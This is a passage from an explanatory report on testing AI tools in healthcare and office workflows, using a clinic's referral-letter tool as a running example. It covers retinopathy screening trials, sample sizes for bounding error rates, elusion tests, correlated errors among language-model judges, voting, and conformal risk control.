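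Google had already tested the model on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of those images were good enough to grade, so the comparison could not show how many the model would reject in a busy screening clinic. The clinic's 500 letters were likewise all legible, so they cannot show how the tool would handle illegible ones.

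Part of the remedy was a revised protocol, described in Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, in which specialists reviewed the rejected images. Previously, those patients had been referred automatically. The new protocol spares some patients a journey without any change to the model.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai trial, which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the model's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 95.4%, about the same as theirs. A specialist also read every image as a safeguard, so the trial did not test the model's output without review.

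Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on that trial, point out that a correctly referred patient may still find no specialist available. They argue that success depends on whether the local health system can treat the people the model identifies. Google has since greatly expanded its screening. James Manyika, one of its senior executives, said in Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) that over 600,000 patients had been scanned in India. That figure doesn't show how many of them were treated.

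### Testing the camera, the staff and the software together

Two years before the Thai fieldwork appeared, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported a US trial that tested the camera and its operator along with the software. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system, IDx-DR, judged whether a patient had more than mild retinopathy, and no doctor had to interpret the image. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took a more detailed set, which a specialist reading centre graded as the reference standard for marking each IDx-DR result right or wrong. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system.

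Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the system produced a result for 96.1% of the participants whom the reading centre had graded. All three exceeded targets set in advance.

The remaining 3.9% were 33 people whose photographs were unusable, and ten of them had the disease. Another 198 people with the disease did get a result, which makes 208 in total, and the system flagged 173 of them. If the clinic sends everyone with an unusable photograph home, the workflow finds only those 173, or 83.2%. If it sends them to an eye specialist, the workflow finds 183, or 88.0%. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the clinic's rule for handling unusable photographs.

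An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Clinic conditions explain only part of the drop in the trial, which also used a stricter reference standard, with photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute some of the drop to lower image quality and to enrolling patients as they came, which made an unusually easy set of cases less likely.

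The trial also shows that retrying helps less when failures share a cause. Only 64.7% of participants got through the photographs at the first attempt, and 76.4% had done so by the third. If each new attempt had had the same chance of success, the figure would have been about 96%. Repeating a photograph helps if the patient blinked, but it does little if a cataract clouds the lens, and cataracts did increase the number of attempts. The remaining 23.6% needed eye drops to widen the pupil, which staff gave when the software prompted them, and most of these participants succeeded soon afterwards.

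In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that makes a diagnosis on its own to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the company ran at eight primary care practices when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. The old figures would not have been enough because the new camera changed the workflow.

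Other screening programmes keep more human review. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes in which software replaced the first human grader. People still assessed every case the software flagged and a random 10% of those it cleared.

The IDx-DR trial ended with the system's result, so it can't show whether the people the system flagged ever saw a specialist. In a later randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye check to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to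 attend specialist follow-up. A workflow can therefore also do better than its model's accuracy would suggest, for instance if patients are more willing to act on a result they get immediately.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Models have improved quickly, so the clinic's managers might reasonably ask whether they could skip this work and wait for the next model. The answer is different for each failure that could affect Mrs Evans's letter.

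| Failure | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Unreadable scan | Partly. It could read fainter text, but not text that the scanner failed to capture. |
| Wrong patient | Partly. It could compare dates of birth and addresses, if the letter and the records contain them. |
| Lost page | No, though it might notice that a letter stops mid-sentence. |
| Misread data field | No. The model's answer was right, and the calendar software misread it. |
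| Full calendar | No. It could raise the alarm, but it can't create a slot. |
| Misunderstood letter | Partly. It could write more clearly, but the patient still has to read the letter and act on it. |

So a better model would reduce three of the six failures and leave the other three mostly as they are. Similarly, a model that could handle darker photographs would have rejected fewer of them at the eye clinics in Thailand, but the clinics would still have had slow internet and too few specialists.

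The arithmetic also limits what the managers can expect from a better model. Suppose, generously, that a new model removed every failure at the extraction and urgency steps, including the lost pages and the misread codes. If the other four steps were still 98% reliable and independent, 92.2% of letters would be handled correctly and 78 a month would still go wrong. Even if the model also read every scan correctly and wrote letters that nobody could misunderstand, failures in matching and booking would still affect about 40 letters a month, compared with the four that the clerk let through in the earlier example.

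A better version of the managers' argument is that a capable AI agent could do more than read the letter. It could phone the family doctor about a missing page, check the calendar to confirm the booking, and ring Mrs Evans to make sure she knows when to come. That might well prevent most of the failures in the table. But the improvement would come from giving the agent new jobs, each of which can fail. It might phone the wrong practice, or discuss Mrs Evans's symptoms with whoever answers her phone. The clinic would have a different workflow, possibly a much better one, and would need to test it from the arrival of the letter to the patient's appointment.

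## How many outputs must be checked to show that errors are rare?

Before the clinic's managers let the tool book appointments without the clerk, somebody should check a sample of its bookings. The number to check depends mainly on how rare the managers need errors to be, and hardly at all on how many letters the clinic receives.

### When every checked booking is correct

Suppose the clerk checks 100 randomly chosen bookings and finds no errors. If the tool gets 1% of its bookings wrong, each one has a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So finding no errors in 100 bookings is weak evidence that the tool's error rate is below 1%.

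In general, if the tool's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random bookings are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time. The number of bookings needed to rule out a given rate therefore comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out | Bookings to check, with no errors found | Time for the clinic to receive that many letters |
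|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9 days |
| 0.4% | 748 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2½ years |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 250 years |

A handy approximation is that *n* clean results support an error rate below 3/*n*. (By the same formula, 250 clean cases, the number in Utah's threshold for prescription renewals, would support a rate below about 1.2%.)

The 95% confidence level means that if the tool's true error rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 outputs would contain no errors at most 5% of the time. The probability that the error rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the clinic knew about the tool before the test.

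The 0.4% in the table is the residual error rate with the clerk in the earlier example. A tool with the same error rate without the clerk would have only a 5% chance of getting through 748 bookings without an error, and a tool with a quarter of that error rate would have a 47% chance. A test that allows no errors therefore fails many good tools. A clinic that wants to avoid this needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few errors.

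### When the check finds errors

If the clerk finds two errors in 300 bookings, the observed rate is 0.67%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. To find it, the clinic adds the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ + 44,850*p*²(1 − *p*)²⁹⁸ = 0.05.

The solution is about 2.1%, roughly twice the limit for a clean sample.

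| Errors found | Upper limit from 300 bookings | Bookings needed for a limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The clinic has to choose a row of this table before it starts checking. If it plans to check 299 bookings, extends the sample to 473 after finding an error, and extends it again to 628 after finding a second, the tool has three chances to pass. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would then pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, instead of 5%. Stopping as soon as the results look good has the same effect, and the chance of wrongly passing the tool rises the more often the managers look. Statisticians have methods for planned interim looks, but these require stricter limits at each look.

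### What the sample has to represent

The formula assumes that the checked bookings are typical of the ones the tool will make later. A sample of Friday's letters might miss problems that occur on a busy Monday, so the clinic should have a computer pick letters at random from all those that arrive. The sample shouldn't include letters that somebody chose because they were easy to read.

It also assumes that the person checking recognises every error. If the clerk catches only 80% of wrong bookings, as in the earlier example, then 299 apparently clean bookings support a true error rate below about 1.25%, not 1%. The clinic could compensate by checking 373 bookings, but only if the clerk's misses are random. If the clerk and the tool both misunderstand the same abbreviation, checking more bookings will not reveal the resulting errors.

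Finally, the tool has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. If the clinic corrects the tool's instructions after finding an error, or the supplier updates the model, the earlier clean results came from a tool the clinic no longer uses. Changes outside the tool matter too, such as family doctors switching to a new referral form.

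These conditions are hard to meet even for modest targets. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says it may be feasible to show by testing that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, but that it is very demanding to make such a test statistically valid.

### Subgroups and severe errors

Some kinds of letter can have an error rate well above the limit for all letters. If 2% of the clinic's letters come by fax, a random sample of 299 will include about six. Even if all six are booked correctly, the upper limit on the error rate for faxed letters is 39%. To support a rate below 1% for faxed letters, the clinic would need to check 299 of them and find no errors.

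The clinic can check extra letters from small groups if it weights each group by its share of all letters when calculating the overall error rate. It can't do this for every possible group, so it should choose the groups in advance, based on where the tool is likely to make more errors or where errors could harm patients most. Because errors cluster within practices, 300 letters from five family practices are weaker evidence than 300 from a hundred.

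Severe errors need their own limit. The managers might accept a wrong day in 1% of bookings but want the tool to mistake an urgent letter for a routine one in no more than 0.01% of all letters. If the clinic checked letters at random, it would need 29,956 with no such errors. But only urgent letters can be mistaken for routine ones, so it could check those alone. If 5% of letters are urgent, 0.01% of all letters is 0.2% of urgent ones, and the clinic would need 1,497 urgent letters with no errors, about a twentieth as many. That is still two and a half years' worth of urgent letters, so the clinic would have to take most of them from its archive and argue that old letters resemble new ones. It would also have to use a doctor's judgement to identify the urgent letters, since the tool's own labels would leave out the ones it missed.

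### Papers that nobody sees again

Some errors, like the missing page of Mrs Evans's letter, may never be noticed. Literature screening can produce many of them. Researchers reviewing the evidence search databases, discard most of what they find after looking at titles and abstracts, and read only the remaining papers in full. If a tool wrongly discards a paper, the review goes ahead without it.

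In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, published in August 2026, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig compared people and language models at screening papers for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. Screening was difficult because a paper can mention eye tracking without dealing with social meaning. A lead reviewer screened 1,131 records. Four trained psychology students split the same records between them, and three models screened all of them in a total of seven runs.

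The team then tried to obtain every paper kept by the lead reviewer, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run on files of about 100 records, or the equivalent Gemini 3 run. They got 859 papers and judged 316 to belong in the review. In the table, recall is the share of those 316 that each workflow kept, and workload is the share of all 1,131 records that it left for somebody to read in full.

| Workflow | Recall | Workload |
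|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 82.9% | 42.2% |
| Four students | 82.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 82.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ten records at a time | 79.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 66.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of about 100 records | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 records | 77.2% | 63.1% |
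| Gemini 3, all records at once | 66.1% | 59.0% |

With files of about 100 records, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people. The lead reviewer spent almost 20 hours screening, while each of those GPT-5.4 runs needed roughly 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. When the same model received all the records at once, it missed 50 more eligible papers. Figalová and colleagues did not vary one feature at a time, so they can't say that file size caused the difference. Still, a reviewer could not have predicted the model's recall from its name alone.

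Recall also means little without the number of records kept, because a tool that keeps every record has perfect recall. Gemini 3.1 found three more eligible papers than the lead reviewer did, but it also kept 164 more records. Every workflow missed at least 16% of the eligible papers, so errors were not rare in any of them.

### Different runs, different experts

The repeated GPT-5.4 run used the same instructions and files a day later. Its recall was almost identical, but the two runs disagreed about 94 of the 1,131 records. Among the eligible papers, 14 were kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second, so whether any of these 29 reached the review would have depended on which run the researchers used.

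The clinic could therefore run its sample of letters through the tool several times to find letters on which the answer changes. But running 300 letters ten times provides less evidence about the error rate than running 3,000 different letters once, because the tool tends to fail on the same letters each time. The misses of the two GPT-5.4 runs overlapped on 40 eligible papers. If the misses had been independent, they would have overlapped on only about nine.

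The lead reviewer and the students made the same decision on 72.8% of the records, while the two GPT-5.4 runs matched on 91.7%. If the lead reviewer and the students had each chosen at random as many records as they actually kept, they would still have agreed on about 51%.

Such disagreement makes a low error rate hard to measure. If two specialists disagree about the urgency of 5% of the clinic's letters, one of them will judge the tool wrong on at least some of those letters, and whether it meets a 1% target may depend on which specialist the clinic asked. The clinic could reasonably have two specialists judge each letter separately, without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settle any differences, much as Asgari and colleagues did with clinical notes. The clinic should also report how often the first two disagreed. It might count a booking as a severe error only when neither of them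 would accept it.

The screening study had a weaker reference standard. Figalová, the lead reviewer, judged the full papers alone after screening the same records herself. She did not see the screening decisions while she read the papers, but the standard may still be biased towards her own earlier ones.

### Sampling the discarded pile

The recall figures also leave out any eligible papers that nobody read. The four workflows that decided which papers to obtain all discarded the same 209 records, and the team couldn't obtain another 63 papers. The GPT-5.4 run on groups of ten, which came later, kept 13 of the 209. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two deserved a full reading.

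Before the comparison began, the lead reviewer had already removed a much larger group of 4,160 records based on their titles alone, and nobody tested how accurate those exclusions were. If 1% of those records were eligible, the review lost about 42 papers at that stage, and the lead reviewer's recall over the whole process was closer to 73% than 83%.

Lawyers have a standard test, called an elusion test, for relevant documents that a search missed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search an archive of hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones. It searches with keywords or with software that learns what is relevant, and somebody then reads a random sample of the discarded documents to see how many are relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that sampling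 the whole archive instead becomes burdensome when relevant documents are rare. If one document in a thousand is relevant, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three relevant ones.

A patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how to interpret the result. Deal Genius had discarded 590,706 documents. It read 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. Philip Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to deal with such disputes, gives this as an elusion rate of 0.08% in his *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*.

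A rate of 0.08% across the pile comes to about 490 relevant documents, with an upper limit of about 1,550. Deal Genius had produced only 54 documents in that round, so its searches could have missed far more than they found. One further search, which O2COOL suggested, found 28 relevant documents, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review another 50. He notes that parties may agree on a benchmark such as 2%, but that they may want to keep searching despite a low elusion rate when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare. In this pile, a 2% rate would amount to almost 12,000 relevant documents.

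An elusion test also samples only the documents set aside as irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test can overestimate recall when used alone, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant. If some of the documents counted as relevant are not, the recall figure is too high.

The clinic's equivalent of the discarded pile is the letters its tool marks as routine. Suppose the tool marks 950 letters a month as routine and 50 as urgent, and all 50 really are urgent. If a specialist rereads 299 random letters from the routine pile and finds no urgent ones, the clinic can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the pile is urgent. But 1% of 950 is nine or ten letters a month, so the tool could still be missing about one in six urgent letters.

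### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, no feasible amount of checking would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft software, where regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They asked what someone could conclude from a test with no failures.

Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

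*t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀).

When the number of further hours, *t*, equals the number of failure-free hours already observed, *t*₀, the probability of no failure in those further hours is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand. To reach a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies of the system running at once, the test would take more than a century.

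Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for many checks. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

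An observer who already has good reason to trust a system can conclude more from the same test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible reasons, including the developer's record and mathematical proof. If all *n* of a developer's previous systems met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will miss its target, and this assumes that it is similar to the old ones. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not by enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

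### Evidence from outside the test

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing alone is not enough, but they are more optimistic about what prior evidence can add. After examining how a system works and how its makers built it, engineers may become, say, 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults. Testing then only has to address the remaining 5% chance that it does, so *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours.

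Confidence in the system can also be established one period at a time, rather than for its whole lifetime at once. If the first year's fleet will fly for 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to begin, and a first year without failures then supports the second year's flights. Philip Koopman, whose criticism Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, objects that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but answer that the risk is acceptable if the prior confidence is well founded, and that the method is unsound if it isn't.

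That condition is hard to meet for language models. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand the inner workings of a machine-learning system well enough to be confident that it has no faults. Engineers could gain that confidence in the clinic's calendar software by inspecting it, but not in the model that reads the letters. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on surrounding an AI model with simpler parts that engineers can understand and check.

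*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the argument and acknowledges that simulation on faster computers now makes very long tests possible. It points out that this leaves other doubts, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. The clinic could generate a million artificial letters overnight and have software grade the bookings. This would give a very precise estimate of how often the tool and the grader disagree about artificial letters, which could differ from how often the tool makes mistakes on real ones.

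Littlewood and Strigini argue that the level of reliability people can validate depends on the system and on what evidence they can collect about it. They reject the idea, often attributed to them, that nobody can validate software beyond a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Because of such limits, some engineers want to drop numerical targets for software and rely on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice does not guarantee a reliable result, and that choosing between two sets of practices still means asking which one leads to fewer accidents.

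Most office tools don't need to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft. If the clinic's tool makes fewer booking errors than the clerk lets through, the clinic can show this in a few weeks. But it can't show in any reasonable time that the tool would overlook an emergency less than once in a million letters. For cases like this, the 1993 paper suggests designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such a claim. It cites British nuclear guidance that never let designers assume software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The clinic could ask family doctors to phone about emergencies as well as write, so that a patient's safety doesn't depend on the tool reading one letter correctly.

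## Can automated checks replace the human reviewer?

The clinic could replace the clerk's review with software that checks every booking, lets most of them through and sends the doubtful ones to a person. How safe this is depends on how many of the tool's errors the software catches, and especially on whether the letters that cause the tool to make errors also cause the software to miss them.

### What a check lets through

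Suppose the tool gets 50 of 1,000 bookings wrong, a higher rate than in the earlier example. A check flags 80% of the wrong bookings (40) and 10% of the correct ones (95). The other 865 take effect without review, and 10 of them (1.2%) are wrong.

If the check instead makes some of the same mistakes as the tool and flags only 40% of the wrong bookings, it releases 885 bookings, of which 30 (3.4%) are wrong. The clinic would not easily notice the difference, because this check flags 115 bookings and the other flags 135.

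In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *s* the share of wrong outputs that the check flags and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags, then

error rate among released outputs = *e*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

The clerk still has to deal with the flagged bookings, and may miss some of the errors in them. As before, the table is based on the assumption that the clerk catches 80% of these errors.

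| | Check flags 80% of errors | Check flags 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings sent to the clerk | 135 | 115 |
| Wrong bookings released without review | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong bookings that the clerk then misses | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong bookings that reach patients | 18 | 34 |

A clerk who checked all 1,000 bookings would miss 10 errors. Using an automated check that finds errors as well as the clerk does would leave patients somewhat worse off, because a person still has to recognise and fix the errors it flags, and may miss some. But the clerk would read only 135 letters instead of 1,000. The extra time per letter might help the clerk catch more errors, though 95 of the 135 flags are false alarms, which might lead the clerk to dismiss real errors too.

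To work out *s*, the clinic needs both the flagged bookings and something like an elusion test on a sample of the released ones.

### Rules and records

The simplest checks are fixed rules that every correct output must satisfy. The clinic's software could refuse any booking for a date in the past, or for a patient whose date of birth differs from the one in the letter. It could also reconcile records, for example by checking each evening that every scanned letter has led to either an appointment or a message to the clerk.

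Such rules would catch several of the failures that could affect Mrs Evans's letter, including some that a better model would not prevent. Checking the date of birth should distinguish the two patients called Margaret Evans. Comparing the appointment date with the urgency that the model chose would show that the calendar had treated "2" as routine. The evening count would detect a request that the calendar had dropped.

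But rules can't detect a wrong value that is plausible. If the tool mistakes an urgent letter for a routine one and books a slot in seven weeks, the booking passes every rule above. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on checking AI output, describes consistency checks as necessary but not sufficient.

Some problems allow a much stronger check. Cook points out that verifying a solution often takes far less work than finding it. An AI system can supply a formal proof that its result is correct, and a program such as Lean will reject the proof if any step is invalid. But a valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Cook examined formally verified collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme and found that it relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The clinic can't use a similar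 proof, because nobody can define in mathematical terms what makes a referral urgent.

### Comparing each claim with its source

Another kind of check splits the output into claims and looks for support for each one in the source. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) mentions several research tools that look for unsupported content, including FactCC and RefChecker. The clinic could build a basic version by making its tool quote the words in the letter that support each fact. Ordinary software could then confirm that the letter contains those words.

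This would catch an invented dose of warfarin. It wouldn't catch a drug that the tool quoted correctly but listed as current when the letter says the patient stopped taking it. Finding omissions would take a second comparison, from the letter to the record, as with the clerk's check. If the scanner lost the second page, both comparisons would pass, because the check would use the same incomplete letter as the tool.

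Comparison with a source can also raise false alarms. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at Meta in which legal experts compared interpretations of regulations with the original text, without knowing whether lawyers or an AI system had drafted them. The experts marked 25.2% of the AI drafts and 12.4% of the lawyers' drafts for references that the text didn't contain. Many of those in the AI drafts were figures that the system had calculated from the text. The experts also marked 28% of the lawyers' drafts as missing key sections, but they saw each passage in isolation, and the lawyers had followed their usual practice of defining a term once for the whole document. Software that compares one passage at a time could make the same mistake.

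### A second model as judge

Deciding whether a sentence supports a claim takes some understanding of both, so developers often use another language model, called a judge, to do it. A judge can catch errors of meaning that fixed rules would miss, but it may accept the tool's errors because it would have made them too.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They gathered 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would produce a match a third of the time, but the pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

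Choosing a judge from a different supplier would help a clinic only a little. Models from the same company matched more often, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company. The clinic would presumably want an accurate judge. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

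Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that both had given. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. The researchers therefore advise measuring each pairing of model and judge against answers known to be right.

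The 60% figure does not estimate how many of the clinic tool's errors a judge would accept, because these judges could check answers only against their own, whereas the clinic's judge could consult the letter. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models that all answered a mislabelled question correctly would appear to share an error.

### Voting among several runs

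Instead of using a judge, the clinic could run the tool three times on each letter and accept any answer that at least two runs give. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, and the runs fail independently, then the chance that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The chance of a wrong majority is at most 2.8%, and could be lower because two wrong runs may give different answers. But if every run gets certain letters wrong, voting won't correct those errors.

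| Cause of the errors | Wrong majority, at most |
|---|---|
| Each run fails independently | 2.8% |
| 5% of letters mislead every run, and the other errors are independent | 5.8% |
| The same 10% of letters mislead every run | 10% |

In all three rows, a single run is wrong 10% of the time. The clinic can see which row best fits its case by running a sample of letters several times and comparing the errors. In the literature-screening study, for example, the two GPT-5.4 runs shared far more errors than independent runs would have.

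Using different models for the vote doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

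*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people forecasting in a crowd.

Voting can still help when there are many different ways to be wrong. Fang and colleagues generated eight free-text answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and picked the answer most similar to the rest. A model judge rated 80.3% of the chosen answers both true and informative, against 69.5% for the standard method of generating one answer. Using the official answers to pick the best of the eight gave 81.5%, so a better way of choosing among them could have added little. Invented details in free text tend to differ from one another, but wrong answers have few ways to differ when a field has only two or three possible values. For the clinic, voting would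 probably do more to remove invented drug doses than to correct the urgency.

Fang and colleagues also show how much a calculated failure rate depends on whether the answers are independent. In their example, four models each produce four answers, 10% of the answers are wrong, and the system fails if at least 70% of the answers agree on something false. If all 16 answers are independent, this happens about once in 100 million cases. If answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, it happens about once in 10,000. The second figure still assumes that different models are independent, which is hard to believe given the results of Kim and colleagues. At Meta, lawyers still sign off on every interpretation that the system drafts.

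### Can repetition guarantee a correct answer?

Rautenberg and Schippkus combine repeated runs with a judge and derive a guarantee for the result. They consider tasks with a fixed input and one clearly correct answer, such as finding a reference number in a letter. If a model is right with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *N* independent runs are all wrong is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A model that is right on only 46% of runs therefore has about a 99.8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten runs.

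The system then has to pick out the correct answer. Rautenberg and Schippkus assume a judge that accepts 25% of incorrect answers and rejects 25% of correct ones. By their formula, if the model is right 46% of the time and the system picks at random from the answers the judge accepts, its choice will be wrong 28% of the time. If each accepted answer must also win a majority of 17 further votes by judges with the same error rates, the system's choice will be wrong about 0.5% of the time.

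In the experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to find the sixth, seventh or eighth word of a short sentence, and the results matched the formula. The judge was a program with access to the right answers, not a language model. It flipped each verdict at random 25% of the time, so its errors were independent by design. The experiments confirm the formula for such a judge, but they don't show whether real judges' errors are also independent.

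An automated judge may accept a particular kind of error more often than it rejects it. If it accepts a certain misreading 60% of the time, a majority of 17 independent votes will accept it about 80% of the time, so adding votes makes the check worse at catching that error.

The same problem affects the repeated runs. Rautenberg and Schippkus treat each run as an independent draw, which is reasonable for a single letter, but the chance of success differs from letter to letter. If the tool misreads one doctor's abbreviation in the same way 90% of the time, a majority of three runs will be wrong 97% of the time. The clinic therefore can't use the tool's average accuracy to calculate how often voting will give the wrong result for that doctor's patients.

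### When the tool declines to decide

If several runs give different answers, or a judge has low confidence, the tool can leave the letter to the clerk. The clinic has to decide how confident the tool must be before it books. The clinic can set this threshold with held-out data, meaning letters with known answers that nobody used to build or adjust the tool. The table shows invented results for 1,000 such letters.

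| Confidence required | Bookings released | Wrong bookings released | Share of all letters | Share of released bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 900 | 18 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 780 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 310 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A method called conformal risk control turns such a table into a guarantee. The clinic first chooses a limit on the share of letters that lead to a wrong, unreviewed booking. It then takes the lowest threshold for which, at that threshold and every stricter one,

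(wrong bookings released + 1) ÷ (held-out letters + 1) ≤ the limit.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next letter will go wrong. For a limit of 0.4%, the clinic would require 95% confidence, because (3 + 1) ÷ 1,001 is just under 0.4%. With fewer than 249 held-out letters, no threshold could meet this limit, and the clerk would have to handle every letter.

The guarantee doesn't require the tool's confidence score to be accurate. If the score is a poor guide to which bookings are wrong, the only effect is that the method sends more letters to the clerk. But the guarantee does depend on several other conditions.

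The most important condition is exchangeability, which means that the held-out letters and the new ones come from the same mix, so any order of them would have been equally likely. A new referral form or an updated model breaks this condition. The answers for the held-out letters must also be correct, and raising the threshold must never increase the quantity the clinic wants to limit. Raising it never increases the number of wrong bookings released, but it can increase their share of released bookings by removing a larger fraction of the correct bookings than of the wrong ones. The basic method therefore limits wrong bookings as a share of all letters. In the example, the 0.4% limit is met even though 0.5% of released bookings are wrong.

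The guarantee is also an average over all letters and over all the held-out samples that the clinic might have drawn. The error rate for faxed or urgent letters could still exceed 0.4%. The guarantee is weaker than the 95% limits in the previous section, which would give an upper limit of about 0.8% for three errors in 1,000.

### Trying again until the check passes

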